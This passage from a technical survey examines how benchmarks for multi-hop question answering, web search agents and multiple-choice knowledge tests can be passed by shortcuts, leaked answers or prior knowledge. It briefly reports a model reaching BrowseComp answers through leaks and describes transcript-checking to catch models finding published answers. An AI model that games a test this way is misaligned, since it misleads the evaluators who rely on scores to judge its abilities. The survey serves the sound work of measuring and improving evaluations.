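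XLNet, a strong language model of 2019, had an answer F1 of 71.9 on HotpotQA, but by the test's measure all but 17.5 points of this came from disconnected reasoning. The much weaker original baseline for HotpotQA also kept about 17.5 points. On a measure that combines the answer with the supporting paragraphs, XLNet was 14 points ahead of the baseline, but only 3 of those points came from connecting facts. The test was checked on a version of XLNet that read one paragraph at a time and so could not connect facts across paragraphs. As expected, it scored almost the same on the test as on the ordinary questions.

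The same shortcut also works on the supporting-facts score. After training on contexts with one supporting paragraph missing, XLNet identified supporting paragraphs with an F1 of 91.2 and supporting sentences with an F1 of 75.7. A system can therefore find many of the right sentences without connecting them.

The 17.5 points are best read as a minimum, because a model that can answer from half the evidence may still connect the two halves when it has both. The test also penalises a model that already knows the missing fact from its training. Trivedi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, which matters more for larger models.

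The researchers also made the benchmark harder by turning each question into a group of three versions, one with both supporting paragraphs and two with one of them removed. The model had to say whether the evidence was sufficient, and a mistake on any version meant no marks for the group. To measure how well a model could score through disconnected reasoning, they trained XLNet to exploit it. It reached 59.8 F1 on the original questions and 40.7 on the new groups.

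### Repair by harder distractor paragraphs

Weak distractor paragraphs were the most common cause of one-step answers in Min and colleagues' sample, so the researchers tried replacing them. They took the 50 Wikipedia paragraphs most similar to each question and used their one-paragraph model to pick the eight it rated most likely to contain the answer. Fewer than 10% of these were among the original distractors.

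With the new kind of distractor paragraph, the model's F1 fell from 67.08 to 46.84. It recovered to 60.10 after the model was retrained on questions with these distractors, although the model still could not combine paragraphs. When the distractors were also restricted to the same type of thing as the gold paragraphs, for example only people, F1 fell to 40.73 and recovered to 58.42 after retraining.

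The new paragraphs therefore removed the cues that the first model had learned, but the retrained model learned others. A benchmark builder who measured only the first model's drop in score would have greatly overestimated how much the new paragraphs improved the benchmark.

### Repair by templates: 2WikiMultihopQA

In *Constructing A Multi-hop QA Dataset for Comprehensive Evaluation of Reasoning Steps*, Ho, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) used a program to write the questions for their benchmark, 2WikiMultihopQA. The benchmark combines Wikipedia with Wikidata, a database that stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. The program looks for two facts that share an entity. For example, Summit Entertainment distributed *La La Land*, and Bernd Eichinger founded Summit Entertainment. A template then turns these facts into a question about who founded the company that distributed the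 film.

For some questions the program uses one of 28 logical rules, such as that a mother's father is a maternal grandfather. "Who is the maternal grandfather of Abraham Lincoln?" sounds like one step, but the reader has to find Lincoln's mother first. The first article must mention the bridge entity but not the answer. The distractor paragraphs describe the same types of thing as the gold paragraphs, to prevent the kind of matching that solved the Lomako question.

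Despite these rules, a one-step model averaged 86.7 F1 over all 192,606 questions. The researchers moved the 154,878 questions it had solved, about 80%, into the training data and drew the development and test sets from the rest. On the finished benchmark, a one-step BERT model scored 55.9, compared with 64.6 on HotpotQA. Much of the difficulty therefore comes from keeping easy questions out of the development and test sets after the program had written them.

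In a sample of 100 questions from 2WikiMultihopQA, Ho and colleagues also found eight in which the article didn't support the database fact. One article describes Rakel Dink as head of the Hrant Dink Foundation, which doesn't establish that she was married to Hrant Dink. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of the Underlying Reasoning Tasks in Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ho, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) found that shortcuts based on word overlap were common in a small subset of HotpotQA but not in 2WikiMultihopQA. However, the supporting sentence is often the first in its paragraph, and more often in 2WikiMultihopQA than in HotpotQA. Adding harmless sentences to the paragraphs lowered scores. In one comparison, exact match (EM) fell by 13.4% for a model trained only to give answers and by 8.9% for a model also trained to identify the evidence.

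### Repair by composition: MuSiQue

*MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) starts from a short calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it answers a question with *k* steps correctly with a probability of at most *p* to the power *k*. With *p* at 0.8, that is 64% for two steps and 41% for four. But the model may also be able to answer the last step without the earlier ones, with probability *r*. If *r* is 0.7, skipping to the last step is more likely to succeed in both cases, and its advantage grows with the number of steps, so a good multi-hop question needs a low *r*.

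MuSiQue builds multi-step questions from single-step questions in five existing datasets, including SQuAD and Natural Questions. Two questions can be combined if the answer to the first is a name that appears in the second. For example, "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" combine into "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The answer is Hifikepunye Pohamba.

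MuSiQue builds multi-step questions from single-step ones, and it tests both halves of a pair with trained models before combining them. It drops the first question if the models can answer it without its paragraph. For the second question, it hides the name that links to the first, as in "Who succeeded ___?", and gives the models the right paragraph along with nine distractors. If they can still find the answer, the second step doesn't depend on the first, and the pair is discarded. Only 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter.

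The researchers combined the surviving pairs into chains and branching structures of two to four steps, and crowdworkers rewrote these as questions in natural English. Each of the 24,814 questions comes with 20 paragraphs. The distractors among them are gold paragraphs from other questions, so they look like real evidence. The researchers also tried to keep single-step questions, their answers and their paragraphs from appearing in both the training and test data.

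The MuSiQue paper compares its benchmark with the two older ones by training the same kinds of model on about 20,000 questions from each and reporting answer F1.

| Test | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with all paragraphs | 84.5 | 83.2 | 78.0 |
| Model that reads one paragraph | 64.8 | 60.1 | 32.0 |
| Model that sees the paragraphs but no question | 18.4 | 50.1 | 3.4 |
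| Model that sees the question but no paragraphs | 19.6 | 27.0 | 4.6 |
| DiRe score | 68.8 | 63.4 | 37.8 |

In the third row, a model that never saw the question got half the marks on 2WikiMultihopQA, which suggests that the benchmark's templates made the answers easy to recognise from the paragraphs alone.

Trivedi and colleagues also removed parts of their procedure to see what each contributed. Without the filter, the one-paragraph model scored 59.2 on MuSiQue instead of 32.0. Replacing the careful split between training and test data with an ordinary random split had a larger effect, raising the same model's score to 85.1. With the random split, a model given no question scored 69.5. When the distractor paragraphs came from all of Wikipedia, the one-paragraph model scored 41.7.

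A second version of the benchmark pairs each question with an unanswerable twin, which has the same wording but no paragraph containing the answer to one of its steps. A model has to recognise which of the two it can answer, and scores zero for the pair if it is wrong about either. On the test set, the one-paragraph model's score fell from 35.7 to 2.3, and the best full model's score fell from 52.3 to 34.8.

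Some disconnected questions survive in MuSiQue. When the researchers reran their filter with models trained on the finished data, only 79.0% of the second questions passed. A model that worked through the steps explicitly scored 57.9, 47.9 and 28.1 on questions of two, three and four steps, falling as the calculation predicts. But a model that answered in one go scored around 42 regardless of the number of steps, as one would expect if it were mostly skipping to the end.

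### Tests on models from 2024 to 2026

All the scores so far come from models from 2018 to 2023, most of which were far smaller than current ones and were trained specifically on these benchmarks. A large language model usually answers from instructions and a few examples, so it has less chance to learn the quirks of one dataset.

Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024), in *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, returned to the older tests with models up to GPT-4 and found that these models mostly ignored misleading word overlap. The researchers suspected that Jiang and Bansal's planted documents had become too easy to dismiss because they connect to nothing else in the context. So they planted pairs of paragraphs that form a complete but wrong chain of reasoning.

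One question asks who created the 2003 remake of a 1983 vehicular combat game by Bally Midway. The game is *Spy Hunter*, and Adam Dawes made the remake. The planted paragraphs describe a different 1983 combat game, *Road Blaster* by Atari, and a 2003 remake by Jonathan Fields. GPT-4 answered correctly without these paragraphs but answered "Jonathan Fields" when they were included. Across the models, F1 fell by up to 45% of its original value. People in a small study had no difficulty with the same material.

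In the *Spy Hunter* example, the wrong answer also takes two steps to reach, so the error differs from the one in 2019. GPT-4 seems to have followed a chain that matched most of the question and missed the detail about the maker. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and the result may not hold for the strongest models of 2026.

MuSiQue is still in use, and Zarrinkia and colleagues describe it as generally considered the hardest of the three benchmarks. But a correct answer to one of its longer questions doesn't show that a model searched many times. *Can David Beat Goliath?* (2026) examined small models trained to search for evidence. One of them, Search-R1, scored slightly higher on three- and four-step questions while averaging only one search. In the paper's follow-up experiments, EM on these questions was only 2% to 5%, so small differences between systems mean little.

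The most recent work on the idea behind the unanswerable twins, *ChainCheck* (Han, Kang and colleagues, 2026), tests whether a model that separates complete evidence from incomplete evidence has followed the chain at all. It pairs a complete set of passages with a broken one and measures how often a system gives the complete set the higher score, with chance at 0.5. On pairs from MuSiQue in which the broken set was missing one step's paragraph, a simple classifier using features such as length and word overlap with the question reached 0.922, because deleting a paragraph changes those features.

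Swapping the name of the bridge entity in the later paragraph breaks the chain without deleting anything, and it lowered the same classifier's score to 0.568. But a swapped name can make a passage read oddly. On 2,214 pairs from HotpotQA, a language model that judged only how probable each passage was, without comparing passages, scored 0.997. The eleven systems under test scored between 0.732 and 0.998.

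To separate the two effects, the researchers made another version of each set with the name changed in both paragraphs, which edits the text but keeps the chain intact. Every system also reacted to this edit. On a separate set of 2,276 HotpotQA pairs, five of the six trained systems, all built on the current model Qwen3.8-27B, reacted more to this edit than to the broken chain.

Han and colleagues also found that only 58.9% of MuSiQue's validation questions share no source documents with the training data, despite the careful split. One possible reason is that a Wikipedia article can supply several paragraphs. The study's results show that a near-perfect score on a test with missing evidence is weak proof of multi-step reasoning. They don't show that current models answer HotpotQA by shortcuts, because the systems tested judged whether evidence was complete and did not answer the questions.

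## What a correct answer shows about search when the model may already know it

The paragraphs supplied with some HotpotQA questions let a model skip a step, and a model that learned the answer in training can skip the entire search. HotpotQA's evidence comes from Wikipedia, which language models are usually trained on, so a correct answer doesn't show whether a system found the fact by searching or learned it in training.

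A correct answer on a search test can depend on what the model already knows, how well it finds evidence, and how well it uses that evidence. Researchers can separate these abilities by running the same questions under different conditions. If they turn off search, the model has only what it knows. If they give it the right documents, it no longer has to find them. If they log what each search returned, they can see whether the model had found the evidence when it answered wrongly.

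### HotpotQA with and without search

*CMASS* (Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues, 2026) compared closed-book and search results on 204 of HotpotQA's bridge questions. It also used questions from three search tests: 80 from BrowseComp-Plus, a version of BrowseComp with a fixed set of documents; 68 from Total Recall QA, which often asks for a count or other total; and 71 from DeepSearchQA, which often asks for a complete list.

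All the systems searched ClimbMix, a fixed collection of 553 million web documents, about 100 times as many as in HotpotQA's full-wiki setting. NVIDIA assembled ClimbMix to train language models, not to fit the questions, so the researchers had to check that each question still had an answer there. AI agents split each question into reasoning steps, or hops, looked for a document to support each step, and searched for rival answers. One of the researchers then reviewed the result.

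Of the 204 HotpotQA questions in the final set, the researchers left 144 unchanged, reworded 13, and narrowed 47 by adding a qualifier. One question asked which award the physicist who identified the Rabi cycle had won. The gold answer is the Nobel Prize, but Isidor Rabi won several awards, so the new version asks about an award he won after 1942 and before 1948. The researchers dropped other questions, including one with an out-of-date gold answer about how many times Margaret Atwood had been shortlisted for the Booker Prize.

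| Model | Correct with search | Correct closed-book | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 193 (94.6%) | 183 (89.7%) | 10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 134 (65.7%) | 75 (36.8%) | 59 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 143 (70.1%) | 56 (27.5%) | 87 |

GPT-6.1 Sol, an OpenAI model and by far the strongest of the three, answered only ten more questions correctly with search. Qwen, the smallest, answered 87 more and overtook Gemma, which had answered more correctly without search. The same 204 questions therefore mostly test Sol's existing knowledge, while Qwen's score on them depends much more on search.

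Each result comes from a single run, so the ten-question difference for Sol might shrink or grow in a repeat. The differences for the smaller models are too large for this to matter much. Question selection probably raised closed-book scores, because the researchers kept a question only if its facts appeared in a collection built for training models. The closed-book instruction to reply "I don't know" rather than guess had the opposite effect.

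Search added more on the other tests. Sol answered 68 of the 80 BrowseComp-Plus questions (85.0%) with search and 42 (52.5%) without. It scored 90.1% with search and 70.4% without on DeepSearchQA, and 94.1% and 86.8% on Total Recall QA. Qwen scored only 5.0% on BrowseComp-Plus without search, but 25 of its 80 replies ran out of space before giving an answer, so the score may understate how much it could answer from memory.

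### What the search logs add

The researchers also measured the searches themselves. Hop groundedness is the share of a question's reasoning steps that at least one retrieved document supports. Document recall is the share of relevant documents that the searches returned. On HotpotQA, Sol's document recall was only 17.2%, but its hop groundedness was 90.2%. Gemma had 18.1% recall and 78.4% groundedness, and Qwen had 19.7% and 83.9%. Groundedness can be high when recall is low because the collection has about 54 relevant documents per HotpotQA question, and one document is enough to support a step.

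Finding more evidence didn't always lead to more correct answers. On Total Recall QA, Qwen's searches found evidence for 85.8% of the steps and Sol's for 79.7%, yet Qwen answered 57.4% of the questions correctly and Sol 94.1%. Sol may reason better from what it finds, but it could also give most of those answers without searching. The logs record what the searches returned but can't show whether the model used it.

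To test more directly how Sol uses evidence, the researchers took the 34 questions across all four tests that it had answered incorrectly with search, turned off its tools and gave it the relevant documents. It then answered 32 correctly, including 10 of its 11 HotpotQA failures. This suggests that Sol can reason from the evidence when it has all of it. However, the researchers repeated only the failures, and Sol would probably have corrected some of them on a second attempt anyway. The test also does not distinguish evidence that Sol never found from evidence that it found and misread.

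### BrowseComp and its fixed collections

BrowseComp's questions are meant to be much more obscure than Wikipedia facts, which a model can easily know. Its writers started from a known answer and worked back to a question, a method *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) calls "inverted construction". A solver has to get from a set of vague clues to one name. Checking a suspected name against the clues is much easier than finding one, which helps a model that already has a name in mind.

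One BrowseComp question, which Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues use to illustrate their review, asks who wrote a letter mentioned in a magazine article. The article was about the native inhabitants of a country, and the letter was a passenger's account of meeting them. The same magazine had published an article 24 to 25 years earlier about the editor's great-aunt, who had served in an area of that country beside the Bering Strait. The answer is Edward Winslow, who sailed on the *Mayflower*.

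The intended route to the answer goes through the great-aunt, the editor and the magazine. At one stage of the review, the agents had identified the great-aunt as Hannah Breece, who taught in Alaska. They also had Winslow's name, though they hadn't found the magazine and had full support for only four of the question's seven clues. A model that knows some early American history could guess Winslow from the last clue alone.

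On the live web, search results also change from day to day, and a score depends partly on the search service. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseComp-Plus*, replaced the web with a fixed collection, which they built in three steps:

1. OpenAI's o3 model received each question with its answer and looked for web pages that supported each clue. It returned no usable evidence for 124 of the 1,266 questions, and the researchers dropped another 137 because they couldn't download all the pages.
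2. Fourteen university students checked the other 1,005 questions, marking the text that justified each clue and searching for more pages where the evidence fell short. They approved 830.
3. Another model split each question into about seven simpler searches, and the researchers added the resulting pages as distractor documents.

The collection has 100,195 documents. Each question has, on average, 76 distractors and about six documents that support its clues. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) notes that the annotators dropped some questions they found too hard to correct, so the remaining 830 may be easier than BrowseComp as a whole.

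With a fixed collection, Chen and colleagues could change only the search method. They compared BM25, a standard word-matching method, with Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a neural model that matches texts by meaning. They also skipped the search and gave the models all the supporting documents.

| Model | Word-matching search | Neural search | Supporting documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4.1 | 14.58% | 35.42% | 93.49% |
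| Qwen3-32B | 3.49% | 10.36% | 83.25% |

Both models could answer most of the questions when given the evidence. They scored about 10 points apart with the documents supplied and 25 points apart with neural search, so they differ more in finding evidence than in using it. Qwen3-32B searched less than once per question on average. The search method also made a large difference to a stronger model, GPT-5, which scored 55.90% with word matching and 70.12% with neural search. Current models score higher than these 2025 models, but a BrowseComp score still measures a model and a search method together.

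Chen and colleagues also enlarged their collection to about 9.8 million documents to check whether its small size had made searching too easy. With neural search, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 10.36% to 7.11%. They concluded that the larger collection didn't change which systems did better, but they tested only two weak models, neither of which scored above 11%.

Later researchers moved the questions to much larger collections. *CORE* (2026) gives the sizes of two versions besides the original BrowseComp-Plus. One uses ClimbMix, and the *CMASS* figures below are for its October 2026 release.

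| Version | Questions | What the system searches |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 1,266 | the live web |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 830 | 100,195 documents |
| BrowseComp-Wikipedia | 232 | 6,083,989 Wikipedia articles |
| BrowseComp-Plus questions in *CMASS* | 80 | about 553 million documents |

Fewer questions can be kept as the collection grows, because the researchers must be able to find support for the clues in it. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues kept 80 of the 830 BrowseComp-Plus questions and revised 43 of them. A score on these 80 is not directly comparable with a score on the 830 or on the 1,266 in the original BrowseComp.

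### When the answers are on the web

A model that searches the live web may also find the benchmark's own questions and answers. Anthropic slightly lowered Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after finding that the model had reached some answers through leaks and other "unintended solutions", according to the model's *System Card* (2026).

Anthropic describes how it guarded against models finding published answers to Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult academic questions. It blocked certain sites, then had another Claude model read the records of every run and flag any in which the tested model might have found such answers. Staff checked the flagged cases by hand and marked the confirmed ones wrong. This method depends on the checker noticing the leak, and an improved checker later found three cases the first had missed.

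A fixed collection makes leaks easier to control because researchers can search it in advance. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues excluded any question if a single document contained both the question and its answer, or every fact needed to answer it. This removes leaks only from the search results, and a model could still have seen the question in training.

### Three experiments on what search contributes

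*LiveBrowseComp* reports three experiments on whether search systems discover answers or mostly confirm guesses they already have. Its main measure is pass@4, which counts a question as solved if at least one of a model's four attempts is correct. Avg@4 is the average score over the four attempts, so it can never be higher than pass@4.

The difference between a model's average score and its pass@k is sometimes small. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 68.0% over five attempts on WebArena, a test of completing tasks on websites, and had a pass@5 of 74.0%. But if a model gets each solved question right in only one of four attempts, its pass@4 is four times its avg@4. A pass@4 of 26% could therefore come with an average anywhere from 6.5% to 26%.

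**Closed-book answering.** Without tools, six models had pass@4 scores between 20.4% and 62.0% on questions from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, Humanity's Last Exam and GAIA, a test for general AI assistants. On BrowseComp, search raised MiniMax M2.5's score by 28.5 points, from 44.5% to 73.0%, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 49.4 points, from 20.4% to 69.8%. Their final scores are close, but search accounts for about two-fifths of MiniMax's and seven-tenths of DeepSeek's.

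These closed-book scores are generous, because the models were told to make their "best educated guess" when unsure and had four chances under pass@4. Comparisons between models are rough because the models ran under different settings. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had to answer without its longer reasoning mode.

The researchers then removed every document from BrowseComp-Plus that contained an answer or supported a clue, so the models could search only irrelevant and misleading documents. All six models did worse with this search than without tools, and average pass@4 fell from 26.1% to 6.2%. MiniMax M2.5's score fell from 44.5% to 8.0%, and Kimi-K2.6's fell from 25.5% to 2.3%.

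*LiveBrowseComp* concludes that the models had relied on search to confirm their own guesses and struggled when it couldn't. That is one plausible explanation, but the instructions also differed between the two conditions. The closed-book prompt asked for a guess, whereas the default search prompt asked for careful research and told the model to avoid unsupported speculation. A model that drops a correct guess because it finds no evidence may be following its instructions. The experiment shows that misleading search results can make a model miss answers it would otherwise have given, but not how often search merely confirms a guess when the evidence is available.

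The researchers traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. They attributed the query to the model if the information appeared first in its reasoning, and to the search results if it appeared first in a document. For every model, more than half of the queries came from the model itself, and the share rose above 60% late in the search.

This finding is the most direct evidence that models guess and check, although good human researchers also work from hypotheses. Starting with a guess is sensible when answers are easy to check, and a query that uses a name from memory can still lead to a document the model didn't know about. But guessing makes a correct answer harder to defend as a measure of discovery, because a model with more knowledge will think of better queries.

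### Questions about recent and obscure facts

The researchers then built a new benchmark, also called LiveBrowseComp, with 335 questions that models are unlikely to answer from memory. Each question depends on a fact published in the 90 days before the benchmark was built. The facts come from public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. Because models can pick up major events quickly, the researchers kept only obscure items, such as films with few votes and no box-office income.

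One question asks for the title of an art film whose director is also its lead actor. Two production companies made the film, and one of them is named after a 1970s budgeting method. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

Three other people then tried to solve each question, and the researchers dropped it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes. Checkers also looked for older web pages that could replace the recent ones, and dropped the question if they could replace them all. In a separate comparison, people who tried for at least two hours before giving up on a question solved 30% of a set from BrowseComp and 31% of a set from the new benchmark, so the new questions seem about as hard for people.

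Every model scored below 2% closed-book on the new questions. With search, eleven models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. These are avg@4 scores, so they can't be subtracted from the pass@4 figures in the three experiments.

| Model, with search (avg@4) | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
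| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |

DeepSeek v3.2 had the lowest BrowseComp score of the eleven models, but on the new questions it beat GLM 5.1, which had been almost 17 points ahead. The two rankings were still related, with a rank correlation of 0.74 (1 would mean the same order). The correlation between BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart was 0.87, but with only eleven models, the difference is modest.

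The models also took longer to answer on the new benchmark. On BrowseComp, they finished a distinct group of questions after very few searches, as one would expect if they already suspected the answers. That group largely disappeared on the new benchmark.

Missing knowledge may not explain the whole drop. Every model used the same search service, and *LiveBrowseComp* acknowledges that scores could partly reflect poor coverage of new and obscure pages. The benchmark will also become outdated as new models train on text from 2026. Keeping it current requires people to write and check new questions, which is expensive.

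Recent facts are also difficult to combine with a fixed collection, because documents gathered before an event can't contain evidence about it. Roig (2025), in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*, invents the facts instead. A program fills a database with fictional people and companies, then uses templates to turn the data into documents such as leases. No model can know these facts in advance, and the program can generate a new set at any time. But the documents are simpler and more regular than the web, so success on them doesn't guarantee success on real ones.

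### Is knowing the answer a fault?

People who use a search system usually want a correct answer, and don't mind if it came from the model's training and the system only used the web to check it. Prior knowledge also helps with searching, just as an experienced librarian finds things faster than a beginner. On this view, a high closed-book score is part of what makes a system good.

A correct closed-book answer also doesn't prove that the model memorised the benchmark. Both *CMASS* and *LiveBrowseComp* point out that the model may have learned the facts from ordinary web pages and put them together. In *CMASS*, Sol answered 183 HotpotQA questions correctly. Only 144 of the questions were unchanged, so it must have answered at least 39 of the 60 revised ones correctly. This is only weak evidence against memorisation, because the revisions didn't change the answers, and a model that remembered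 the original question could often still reply correctly.

A model that already knows an answer might also have been able to find it by searching, so Sol's small gain on HotpotQA is a poor measure of its search ability. Sol missed only 21 questions without search, and its net gain with search was 10, or 48% of the possible gain. Gemma gained 59 out of a possible 129 (46%), and Qwen 87 out of 148 (59%). These percentages differ much less than the raw gains. But the comparison is slightly unfair to Sol, since the 21 questions it couldn't answer from memory were probably the hardest.

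The objection to a mixed score is that it doesn't transfer to tasks where the model lacks the knowledge, such as questions about last week's events or a company's private files. A buyer who chose GLM 5.1 over DeepSeek v3.2 for such work because of their BrowseComp scores would have chosen the model that did worse on recent facts. Publishing the closed-book score next to the search score would at least warn the buyer, and it requires only one more run of the same questions without tools.

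### Evidence retrieved but not used

Models can also fail after retrieving the right document. Zarrinkia and colleagues saw this on HotpotQA, where the retrieved text often contained the gold answer to questions their models got wrong. The *LiveBrowseComp* experiments measured how often a model used supporting evidence, in its reasoning or its final answer, within three rounds of retrieving it. For the four models reported, the rate ranged from 24.7% for GLM-5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. This measure may be harsh, since a model might return to a document later, or not need a second document that repeats a known fact.

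Wei, Huang and colleagues (2026) sorted wrong answers on 1,000 MuSiQue questions by cause in *Beyond Retrieval Failure*. One example asks who married the publisher of the abolitionist newspaper *The North Star*. The publisher was Frederick Douglass, and his wife was Helen Pitts Douglass. A system might settle on William Cooper Nell, who wrote for the paper, and use its remaining searches on Nell's marriage. The right passages would be missing from its results, but the search engine could have returned them if the system had searched for Douglass's marriage.

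Their baseline system gave 551 wrong answers, and in 382 of them it had never retrieved a passage it needed. The researchers then gave the system a checklist of open sub-questions, without changing the search engine or the documents. Wrong answers with missing evidence fell to 234, so the baseline system could have reached much of that evidence. But total wrong answers fell only to 533. Reasoning errors rose from 9% to 26% of failures, and cases where the system gave up rose from 7% to 13%.

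Part of the rise in reasoning errors comes from how the researchers labelled them. If the system ticked off a checklist item before it had enough evidence, they counted a reasoning error, even if a passage was missing. The baseline had no checklist, so the same mistake there usually counted as missing evidence. All the systems also used GPT-4o-mini, an older and fairly weak model, to write the answers. The experiment still shows that fixing the search doesn't fix every answer that lacked evidence.

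*AgentHop* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 19 models found the papers they needed and, separately, how well they used them. It has 1,011 four-option questions about computer science papers. A model starts from one paper and follows citations to the one or two papers that contain the answer. Paper recall is the share of runs in which the model opened at least one section of every paper it needed. The conversion rate is the share of those runs that ended with the correct answer.

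| Model, on questions that need two papers | Paper recall | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3 Pro | 75.2% | 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.7% | 85.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60.0% | 89.1% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.1% | 86.1% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 56.9% | 50.4% |

Gemma and Kimi found both papers about equally often, but Kimi then answered only half the questions correctly. Better search would help Gemma most, while Kimi also needs to make better use of what it finds. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet had almost the same overall accuracy (77.5% and 76.6%), but Opus found both papers much more often.

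The conversion rate measures more than reasoning, because a model can open a paper without opening the right section. Gemini-3 Pro opened at least one section of both papers in 75.2% of runs, but reached the sections with the evidence in only 65.5%. A model that finds all the evidence but runs out of its allowance before answering also counts as failing to convert.

Some models could answer without opening any paper. Park and colleagues ran the same questions closed-book, where guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.3 codex scored 48.6% closed-book and 82.5% with all its tools. It may have known some of the papers, or picked out the right option from the wording of the four choices.

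## What the listed options give away in multiple-choice tests

A multiple-choice question shows the model the correct answer among wrong ones. If the wording sets the correct option apart, a model can pick it without working out the answer. Researchers check for this by hiding the question, showing only the options, and measuring the share of questions the model still answers correctly, called options-only accuracy.

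### MMLU, MMLU-Pro and GPQA

MMLU, by Hendrycks and colleagues, gives four options per question. By 2024 the leading models all scored between 86% and 88% on it, which made them hard to tell apart. *MMLU-Pro* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is a harder version. It drops 5,886 questions that most of eight small models had answered correctly and adds science and engineering problems from three other sources. GPT-4-Turbo wrote enough wrong options to bring each question up to ten. Experts then deleted the supposedly wrong options that turned out to be correct, so only 83% of the 12,032 questions have ten options, and the average is 9.47. Random guessing scores slightly more than 10%.

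The newer test, MMLU-Pro, separated the models more than MMLU did. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by one point on MMLU and by nine points on MMLU-Pro, where it scored 72.6%.

The standard version of GPQA, the specialists' science test, is now GPQA Diamond, which consists of its 198 hardest questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, a question is in this subset only if two experts answered it correctly and most of the skilled non-experts got it wrong. The best models had scored about 94% on it by June 2026, according to the benchmark tracker labindex.

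### Why choosing is easier than answering

One of MMLU's mathematics questions asks how many daps equal 42 baps, given that 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps. The options are 28, 21, 40 and 30. Instead of working out the conversion from baps back to daps, a solver can convert each option to baps until one gives 42. The answer is 40, since 40 daps equal 70 yaps, which equal 42 baps.

Chandak and colleagues point out that anyone who can check whether a proposed answer is right can also choose from a list, by checking every option. The reverse doesn't hold, because a person choosing from a list knows that one option must be correct and only has to find the most likely one. Producing an answer is usually harder still, because the possible answers are no longer limited to four or ten. Exceptions include questions like "name an odd number", where nearly any attempt will do.

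Some questions also have a single correct answer only because of the listed options. Inspect Evals' *GPQA* page, part of a UK government library of AI tests, shows a physics question about two quantum states with lifetimes of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸ seconds. It asks which of four energy differences would make the two levels clearly distinguishable. Of the four, only 10⁻⁴ electronvolts is large enough, but without the list, 10⁻³ would also be correct. Questions like this need rewriting before they can be used in a free-form test.

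### Picking the answer with the question hidden

Chandak and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the correct option without seeing the question. Trained on one part of each benchmark and tested on another, it scored 39% on MMLU and 41% on MMLU-Pro.

The two figures look alike, but guessing gets 25% on MMLU and only about 10% on MMLU-Pro. A simple correction puts them on the same scale, where *k* is the number of options:

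corrected score = (accuracy − 1/*k*) ÷ (1 − 1/*k*)

On a scale corrected for guessing, 0 means no better than chance and 1 means every question right. The corrected score for MMLU is (0.39 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 0.19. For MMLU-Pro it is (0.41 − 0.10) ÷ 0.90, or 0.34, and using the true average of 9.47 options gives the same result to two decimal places. A program that recognised the right option in 19% of MMLU questions and guessed the rest would score 39%. To score 41% on MMLU-Pro, it would have to recognise the right option in 34% of questions.

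| Benchmark | Options | Options-only accuracy after training | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4 | 39% | 0.19 |
| MMLU-Pro | about 10 | 41% | 0.34 |
| SuperGPQA, a larger test modelled on GPQA | 10 | 34% | 0.27 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10 | 51% | 0.46 |
| TruthfulQA v2, common misconceptions | 2 | 83% | 0.66 |

Some of the cues are easy to see. One MMLU-Pro question asks which cell components bacteria lack. The right option lists six components and is much longer than the other nine options. Another question asks for a change in entropy. Nine options end in J/K, and the right one is "0", with no unit.

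### Why ten options leaked more than four

Extra options make guessing harder only if they are believable. MMLU-Pro adds six options generated by a single model to the four that people wrote for an exam. If the added options share a style, a classifier can learn to reject them.

A classifier that spotted all six machine-written options would only have to choose among the original four, so the added options would contribute little. Qwen3-4B's scores roughly fit this, at 39% with the original four options and 41% on MMLU-Pro. For questions from two of the other sources, GPT-4-Turbo also wrote the first three wrong options, so the right answer may stand out even more. Chandak and colleagues saw stronger leakage, with the classifier scoring 61%, on an imitation of MMLU in which a model had written all the questions and options.

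This explanation is plausible, but nobody tested it by keeping the questions fixed and changing only who wrote the options. MMLU-Pro has different questions from MMLU as well as more options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) offers some support for the explanation. Its automatic checks flagged implausible wrong options in 17% of MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 7% in MMLU, and more than one correct option in 22%, compared with 10%. In one question about a change in atomic number, the gold answer is "zero" and one of the supposedly wrong options is "does not change".

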